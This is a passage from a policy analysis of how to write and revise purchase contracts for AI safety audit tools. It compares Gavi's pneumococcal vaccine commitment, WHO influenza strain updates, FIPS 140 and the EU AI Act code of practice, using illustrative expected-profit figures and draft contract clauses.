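Gavi was committed to less than its headline figures suggest. UNICEF had to order at least 20% of a supplier's annual commitment in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. In Gavi's example, a firm offering 50 million doses a year was therefore guaranteed orders for 22.5 million doses over the three years. At a subsidy of $3.50 a dose, that guaranteed the firm about $79 million of its $375 million share, and the rest depended on demand.

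Gavi and the World Bank could also suspend payments. Most of the grounds were specific, such as the withdrawal of a vaccine's licence or the manufacturer's insolvency. The broadest was "an irremediable dilution" in how far the commitment was meeting its objectives. The two bodies had to agree that this had happened and then spend up to 60 business days, or another agreed period, looking for a remedy. If they found none, they could cancel. A suspension during the first three years also reopened the quantities of the guaranteed orders to negotiation. If the parties couldn't agree on new quantities within two months of the suspension ending, UNICEF no longer had to place those orders.

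An AI buyer might want a similarly broad right to cancel in case a major change in model architecture makes the project pointless. A seller could accept this if the buyer agreed to pay a large enough cancellation fee for a tool that meets the original requirements. A $67 million fee would cover the seller's expected cost however likely cancellation was, because 0.6 × $67 million is about $40 million. If both sides put the chance of cancellation at 50%, $33 million would be enough. But a buyer that must pay $67 million to cancel saves only a third of the payment it promised.

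Sellers also need a right to leave the contract. UNICEF could change its standard purchasing terms at any time, but a supplier told of a material change had 30 days to give notice and could leave 90 days later without penalty. This right helps a company that can sell elsewhere, but does little for one that has spent $40 million on a tool for a single buyer.

### Four designs compared

The buyer can combine these terms in four main ways. It can fix the requirements, allow them only to be loosened, allow changes in both directions within limits, or make a base payment for the original requirements and pay separately for updates.

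Suppose the seller has built a working tool, and one of four things has happened by delivery:

- There is a 50% chance that the tool meets the original requirements and works on current models.
- There is a 25% chance that it meets them but works on current models only after an adaptation, which costs $10 million and succeeds 80% of the time.
- There is a 15% chance that it meets them but no adaptation would help.
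- There is a 10% chance that it works on current models but nobody can meet the original requirements any more, perhaps because a developer has withdrawn a model that the test needs.

In the third design, the buyer can demand the $10 million adaptation at the seller's expense but can't demand anything harder. In the fourth, the buyer pays $70 million for meeting the original requirements, loosened if necessary, and $30 million more if the tool works on current models. The percentages below assume that the seller has built a working tool, but the last column includes the 40% chance that it hasn't.

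| Design | Buyer gets a tool that works on current models | Buyer pays for one that doesn't | Buyer refuses one that does | Seller's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 50% | 40% | 10% | $14.0 million |
| Loosen only | 60% | 40% | 0% | $20.0 million |
| Both ways within limits | 80% | 15% | 0% | $15.5 million |
| Base payment plus paid updates | 80% | 20% | 0% | $14.9 million |

Allowing the requirements only to be loosened is safest for the seller, but the buyer is as likely to pay for an obsolete tool as with fixed requirements. This suited the pneumococcal vaccines better than it would suit an audit tool, because the vaccines had caused much of the change in strains. The last two designs give similar results. With a base payment, the buyer wastes money slightly more often but loses $70 million each time instead of $100 million.

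The third and fourth designs differ more if the seller distrusts the buyer. Under the third, the seller would expect to lose money if it saw more than a 28% chance that the buyer would misuse the clause and pay nothing. Under the fourth, the base payment alone would cover the seller's expected cost even if the buyer unfairly refused every update, as long as the buyer still waived requirements that nobody could meet. A buyer without a record of fair dealing should therefore prefer the fourth design. If the buyer has a good record, or an independent body controls the changes, the third gives the seller a stronger reason to adapt, because the whole $100 million depends on adapting.

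These results depend on the invented probabilities. If the chance that no adaptation would help were 40% instead of 15%, both designs would often pay for useless tools, and the buyer would do better to shorten the contract. The fourth design could read:

> The buyer will pay $70 million for a tool that meets the requirements in Annex A as they stood when the seller registered. The buyer may relax a requirement that no seller can meet by the delivery date, but may not tighten one. The buyer will pay a further $30 million if the tool also passes on the current panel. The buyer may change the rules for that panel once a year, with six months' notice, and must publish its reasons and an estimate of the cost to sellers. The buyer may not cancel the first payment, but may cancel the second if the current panel can no longer be tested.

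Even with this wording, someone must decide whether a requirement has become impossible and whether a cost estimate is honest. If the buyer alone decides, the seller is again relying on the buyer's good faith.

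## Choose who may revise the requirements

The buyer can give decisions about the requirements to a separate body, as Gavi did for the pneumococcal vaccines, so that sellers don't have to rely on the buyer's good faith. That body has to keep up with changes in AI models, but most bodies that write technical requirements work much more slowly than AI developers do.

### What the body has to do

A specification body interprets the requirements, such as by deciding whether a merged model belongs to an existing family. It also tests tools or supervises the testers, revises the requirements when the update clause allows, and hears complaints from sellers. Hearing complaints conflicts with the other jobs because a seller will usually be complaining about the body's own test or its interpretation of a requirement.

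Many of the people who best understand language models work for the companies that build them, or depend on those companies for access or funding. A body of these people might be reluctant to approve a tool that would embarrass a developer. Outsiders would be more independent, but they might not be able to tell whether a tool had found a hidden objective or only a trace of how testers planted it.

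Access to unreleased models causes a similar conflict. A body that knows a developer is about to drop attention layers can change the panel in time. But developers will share such plans only with people they trust, and they can stop sharing them after an unwelcome decision. Independence can also slow decisions, since consulting sellers, developers and outside experts takes months, though it makes a decision harder to challenge.

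### Who sat on the pneumococcal committee

Under Gavi's *Independent Assessment Committee Charter and Bylaws* (2011), the committee had nine to eleven members, who served in a personal capacity for terms of up to six years, renewable once. A separate panel from Gavi, the World Bank, WHO and two associations of vaccine manufacturers chose them, so manufacturers had a say in who would judge their products. Gavi wanted expertise in public health, health economics, vaccine business development, the economics of the vaccine industry, contract law, public-private finance, and clinical performance and delivery. The committee could include lawyers and economists because WHO did most of the laboratory science.

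Gavi still had considerable influence over the committee. Its executive secretary appointed the interim chair in 2008, and the selection panel gave the same person the permanent post the next year. Gavi's staff ran the committee's secretariat and drafted its minutes. Members needed Gavi's written consent to speak to the media about the commitment, and Gavi and the World Bank could amend the charter after taking the committee's advice.

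The conflict rules covered financial and professional interests, including those of relatives, employers and close associates. A member with a conflict could not discuss or vote on the matter. The April 2010 minutes list one member as a consultant for WHO, whose report the committee was reviewing, but the members confirmed that they had no conflict that would affect the decision.

The voting rules could make decisions impossible in a field with few independent experts. Seven members made a quorum, and a decision needed the votes of two thirds of those present. Members with conflicts of interest could not vote but counted towards the quorum, and a meeting could go ahead with up to three of them. If seven people attended and three had conflicts, a decision would need five votes, but only four people could vote. A buyer who copies these rules for AI should count only the members who can vote.

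### How WHO and the committee divided the work

Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment Procedures Memorandum* (2011) divides assessment of the specification's 13 criteria between WHO and the committee. WHO assessed eight, including immune response, safety, storage and packaging, as part of prequalification, its procedure for approving vaccines that UN agencies may buy. The committee assessed the other five: serotypes, target age group, dosage schedule, route of injection, and the form and volume of the dose.

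The committee could not consider a vaccine that WHO had rejected. If WHO approved a vaccine, it sent the committee a written report on its eight criteria, and the committee made the final decision on the whole specification. Most of the committee's own criteria needed little judgement, such as whether a dose had a standard volume of 0.5 ml.

Gavi's published dates show how quickly the committee acted once WHO had finished.

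| Vaccine | Application to the committee | WHO approval | Committee decision | Days from WHO approval to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synflorix, two-dose vial | 9 March 2010 | 19 March 2010 | 16 April 2010 | 28 |
| Prevnar 13, single dose | 15 January 2010 | 19 August 2010 | 23 August 2010 | 4 |
| Prevnar 13, four-dose vial | 20 May 2016 | 14 July 2016 | 9 August 2016 | 26 |
| Synflorix, four-dose vial | 19 July 2017 | 16 October 2017 | 17 October 2017 | 1 |

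The committee approved all four unanimously. Its call on Synflorix in April 2010 lasted five hours, according to Gavi's *AMC Independent Assessment Committee (IAC) Eligibility Determination Meeting* (2010). Gavi recorded that the Prevnar 13 call that August took 90 minutes. Nine of the 11 members joined each call.

These figures leave out the time WHO spent before the companies applied to the committee. GSK said it had submitted its two-dose vial to WHO in January 2008, according to *The Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2013), an evaluation Gavi commissioned from the consultancy Dalberg. By that account, WHO took about 26 months.

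Such a wait would be much worse for the audit tool. If a tool fitted to particular models has a half-life of 12 months and the seller doesn't refit it, the chance that it still applies is 93% after 38 days, the time from GSK's first application to the committee's decision. After Pfizer's 220 days the chance is 66%, slightly less than the seller in the example needs, and after 26 months it is 22%.

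### Decisions without appeal

The committee decided "in its sole discretion". A manufacturer could not appeal its decisions to any other body or tribunal, but it could resubmit a rejected vaccine at a later meeting. When it registered, it also had to accept that the committee might reject a vaccine that met the conditions. Under the registration agreement, other disputes went to three arbitrators in The Hague if the parties couldn't settle them within 20 business days.

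Making the committee's decisions final saves the buyer from years of litigation. Pfizer and GSK could accept this because they also sold their vaccines elsewhere, but the seller of the audit tool has only one customer. Suppose the seller had a 71% chance of being paid for a working tool, before accounting for the committee. If it also feared a 10% chance of an unfair refusal that it couldn't challenge, its chance of being paid would fall to 64%, and it would not start work.

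The buyer could allow appeals on narrow grounds, such as an undisclosed conflict of interest or a breach of the test procedure. Arbitrators could decide these without knowing anything about AI. They would struggle with a complaint that the committee had misjudged the tool, so it would be better to have a different laboratory test the tool again.

### Changing the vaccine specification

The committee could loosen the requirements only if WHO recommended the change. It could open an inquiry and ask WHO to consider less stringent requirements. If WHO proposed a change, the committee approved or rejected it under the procedure for the original specification. To approve it, the committee had to be satisfied that WHO had followed its own process in all respects and that the change would not materially harm the commitment's objectives.

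Requiring two bodies to agree protects sellers against a sudden change by either, but revisions then depend on two timetables. The committee's chair could call a special meeting on 15 business days' notice. The charter set no deadline for WHO to act.

The charter also left no room for small corrections. The specification required WHO approval under a named procedure from 2005, and by 2016 that reference was obsolete. Gavi's *Advance Market Committee (AMC) Independent Assessment Committee (IAC) Eligibility Determination Meeting* (2016) records that WHO pointed this out to the committee, and notes the replacement document. The committee approved the vaccine the same day. This was sensible, but the charter allowed the committee to modify the specification only if no manufacturer could meet it, and at least one plainly could. An AI buyer should explicitly allow its revising body to replace obsolete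 references and correct errors, provided the change makes no seller's task harder.

### What the evaluators found

Dalberg concluded in 2013 that the need for the committee had "not yet been proven". The committee hadn't met since August 2010, although its bylaws required a meeting at least once a year. Some interviewees took this as a sign that the commitment was running smoothly. One said that a committee might have mattered more if UNICEF, Gavi and WHO had been less suited to the work. An AI buyer is closer to that situation, because it has no counterpart to WHO's prequalification.

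The committee did help with one change. In November 2009 Gavi revised its rules on which countries it would support, which would have cut expected peak demand by a quarter, or 50 million doses. Gavi's board and the committee then adjusted the commitment's terms so that countries losing Gavi's support could still buy vaccines under it, which restored the original forecast.

The most serious dispute was about the two-dose vial. GSK's vaccine had no preservative, so health workers had to throw away an opened vial at the end of each session. The specification allowed this. But earlier multi-dose vaccines without preservative were freeze-dried powders, which staff could easily recognise, and WHO worried that staff would mistake the new liquid for a vaccine they could keep after opening. It asked GSK for a year-long field survey in Kenya, which was part of the reason other countries introduced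 the vaccine nearly a year late.

GSK complained that it had first raised the vial with WHO in 2007 and got no clear position until the second quarter of 2009. A senior WHO doctor also called the episode an inconsistency in the process. The committee could not help because it had the power to resolve only disputes about its own responsibilities. An AI buyer should give whoever hears complaints the power to hear those about the testers, and should set deadlines for the testers.

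Dalberg suggested that future commitments offer a review of open questions before manufacturers invest in expensive development. This could be worth a lot to the seller in the example. Suppose a working tool has a 15% chance of being refused over a disputed word and a 75% chance of surviving every other risk. Without a review, the chance of payment is 0.85 × 0.75, or 64%, and the seller expects to lose about $1.8 million. If the seller can get a binding answer before spending anything, it will drop the project in the 15% of cases where the answer is unfavourable. In the other cases it expects to make $5 million, so its overall expected profit is about $4.3 million.

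The evaluators also doubted that experts could write detailed requirements for protein vaccines years ahead, because the methods for measuring the vaccines' effect were still being developed. A buyer of AI tools faces the same difficulty, so the body that revises its requirements needs some power to fill gaps later.

### Influenza strains: a narrow revision twice a year

WHO revises its recommendation for the contents of influenza vaccines at consultations held every February for the northern winter and every September for the southern one, according to *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026). National or regional authorities then approve the composition for their own countries. WHO published its recommendation for the 2026–27 northern season on 27 February 2026, and EMA, the EU's medicines regulator, followed with *EU recommendations for the seasonal influenza vaccine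 composition for the season 2026/2027* (2026), dated 26 March.

The schedule is set by production time, because companies need at least six months to make the vaccine for campaigns that start in late summer or early autumn, as CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains to be included in fall flu* explains. A new variant of the H3N2 virus began to spread in autumn 2025, too late for that winter's vaccine. According to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Updates Flu Vaccine in Response to Rapid Spread of New Variant*, the experts met for four days before WHO announced the update. But the first vaccine made to match the variant came about a year after it began to spread.

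WHO doesn't change a vaccine strain just because a review is due. Its *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (September 2025) still included a B virus from 2021. Five months later, WHO replaced that virus and the H3N2 virus but kept the H1N1 virus it had chosen in September.

The wording is also useful to a buyer. WHO recommends a virus "like" a named one, such as an A/Missouri/11/2025 (H1N1)-like virus, so a manufacturer can use an equivalent. It also gives separate lists for vaccines grown in eggs and those made by other methods. A panel of AI models could similarly list a reference model for each type of access, and testers could substitute a model of the same design if the developer withdraws the reference model.

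Everything except the strains stays much the same from one season to the next, so manufacturers can accept a new target twice a year. WHO also doesn't buy the vaccines, so it saves no money by choosing an awkward strain. An audit-tool buyer could get much of this benefit by letting a body revise only the panel every six months. If a refit takes six weeks, sellers could respond much faster than vaccine manufacturers.

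### FIPS 140: a purchasing standard that took 18 years to replace

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data inside a product. Federal agencies must use validated modules when they encrypt sensitive unclassified information, so the standard works much like a purchase specification. The vendor pays an accredited private laboratory to test its module. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian partner agency then review the laboratory's report and issue a certificate.

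FIPS 140-2 dates from May 2001. NIST said it would review the standard every five years, and it began work on a successor in 2005. It published drafts in 2007 and 2009, then dropped them and based FIPS 140-3 on an international standard. It approved FIPS 140-3 in March 2019, almost 18 years after FIPS 140-2. FIPS 140-3 cites the 2012 edition of that international standard, which was already seven years old at approval.

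Laboratories could start submitting modules under the new version in September 2020. Vendors commonly waited more than a year for a certificate after the laboratory finished its tests. A certificate covers the version of the module that the laboratory tested, so a vendor that fixes a security flaw during the wait may have to choose between the safer version and the certified one. A seller that updated its audit tool while testers were still evaluating the old version would have the same problem.

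NIST's transition plan set 21 September 2026 as the last day for FIPS 140-2 certificates, seven and a half years after NIST approved the new standard. The certificates would then move to a historical list. Agencies could keep using modules on that list in existing systems, but were supposed to choose currently validated ones for new systems. An overlap that long protects vendors' investment, but for AI tools it would leave certificates in force long after the models they referred to were gone.

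NIST also publishes implementation guidance that tells laboratories how to apply the standard, and it updates this guidance far more often than the standard. An AI buyer can do the same by putting stable requirements in the contract and worked examples of borderline cases in a document that the body can revise quickly.

### The EU's AI standards and code of practice

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, relies partly on technical standards for its detailed rules. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law. The European Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The two bodies missed it, and in October 2025 adopted exceptional measures intended to deliver the main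 standards by the end of 2026.

The Commission organised a code of practice for general-purpose models, which include large language models. Independent experts led the drafting, with about 1,000 participants. They began in September 2024, missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025, and published the code on 10 July, about three weeks before the obligations took effect. Nine months is fast for a process with so many participants, but a buyer couldn't wait that long each time a developer changed its models.

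Under the Act, the Commission's AI Office is to encourage reviews of the code when appropriate, particularly as standards appear, but there is no fixed interval. The code reduces the need for revision by requiring "state of the art" methods, for example in model evaluations. This is a floating reference that names no document, so the duty becomes stricter as methods improve, without anybody amending the text.

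The phrase "state of the art" is reasonable for a company that can discuss its methods with a regulator every few months. A seller with one payment at stake can't easily work out what the phrase will mean in three years. If the buyer wants to use it, the body should publish a list each year of the methods that qualify, and the contract should say which year's list applies.

### How revision times compare with model change

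The last column divides each time by 14 months, the median period for which Anthropic kept its retired Claude models in service.

| What the body does | Time taken | Model lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumococcal committee: from application to decision, 2010 | 1 to 7 months | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| WHO: from one influenza recommendation to the next | 5 to 7 months | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| EU: drafting the code of practice | 9 months | 0.6 |
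| Influenza: from a variant's rise to a vaccine that matches it | About 12 months | 0.9 |
| EU: from the request for AI standards to the target date for delivery | About 43 months | 3 |
| NIST: from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3 | About 214 months | 15 |

The leading model has changed about every seven weeks, and none of these bodies could revise its requirements at that pace. Model lifetimes are a fairer comparison, because a tool has to work on the models people use. Only the committee and the influenza system finish well within one model lifetime, and both deal with narrow questions under existing rules. The FIPS and EU delays come from writing whole standards. Choosing five models for a panel is a much smaller task, so those delays don't show that NIST or CEN would be slow to do it.

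Changes in architecture are rarer. The buyer in the example needs to revise the planting methods at most once or twice in three years, so a body that could revise them within nine months would probably cope with most of these changes.

### Who could do this for AI safety tools

National AI security institutes are the strongest candidates on technical knowledge and early access to models. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, and published results within about four weeks of each launch. This shows they can examine an unreleased model quickly, although neither test required them to judge a seller's product or decide a payment.

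Developers gave the institutes access voluntarily, so an institute that approved a tool developers didn't want might lose it. A government may also be the buyer, or may want its own country's developers to look safe. An institute's priorities can change too. The American institute got a new name and a revised mission in June 2025, less than two years after its creation was announced. A three-year contract should therefore name a substitute in case an institute withdraws.

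Standards bodies have procedures for consulting many companies and recording objections. But companies often supply the experts who write the standards, and some would be selling audit tools or building the models that the tools examine. Standards bodies are useful for requirements that change slowly, such as how to store model weights securely, but the evidence from FIPS 140 and the EU is strong enough to rule them out for any requirement that has to change between signing and delivery.

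A committee created by the contract can act fastest, because it has no other business and the contract sets its deadlines. Nine members working 20 days a year at $2,000 a day would cost only $360,000 a year, or about $1.1 million over the three years of the example. But the pneumococcal committee was quick partly because WHO had already done the testing, and a new AI committee would have no laboratory. It would also need nine members who understand the subject and have no stake in the result.

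The voting rule affects a seller's chance of payment more than a buyer might expect. Suppose nine members vote on a tool that deserves payment, and each has an independent 80% chance of judging it correctly. If approval needs six votes, as under the pneumococcal committee's rule, the tool has a 91% chance of approval. A seller that otherwise had a 71% chance of payment would then have a 65% chance and would expect to lose money.

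The buyer can reverse the rule, so that a tool that has passed the test earns the payment unless six members vote to refuse it. A deserving tool then earns the payment more than 99% of the time. But a tool that should fail, perhaps because it detects only traces of the planting method, also earns it about 9% of the time. These figures assume that members make mistakes independently. People with the same training will often make the same mistakes, so the committee needs members from different technical backgrounds.

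The best arrangement for the audit tool is probably to give the testing to an institute or an independent evaluator such as METR, and the interpretation and revision to a small committee. A few committee members could see developers' plans in confidence and tell the others only what the panel needs, for example that it should include a model without attention layers. Gavi's bylaws allowed advisory sub-committees of two or more members, which had no power to decide anything. The contract could say:

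The testing body will choose the panel and report each test result within eight weeks. The committee will answer written questions about the requirements within 30 days, and its answers will bind the buyer. If a tool passes the test, the buyer will pay unless two thirds of the committee's voting members refuse approval within 30 days and publish their reasons. A seller may ask arbitrators to set aside a refusal because of an undisclosed conflict of interest or a breach of procedure.

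The eight weeks leave time for METR's one or two weeks of runs and for human review of how the tool reached its answers. With the 30 days for a vote, the seller would wait up to about three months for its money. A tool with a 12-month half-life has a 16% chance of becoming outdated in that time. The contract should therefore base the decision on the panel as it stood when the test began, and cover newer models through the separate payment for updates.
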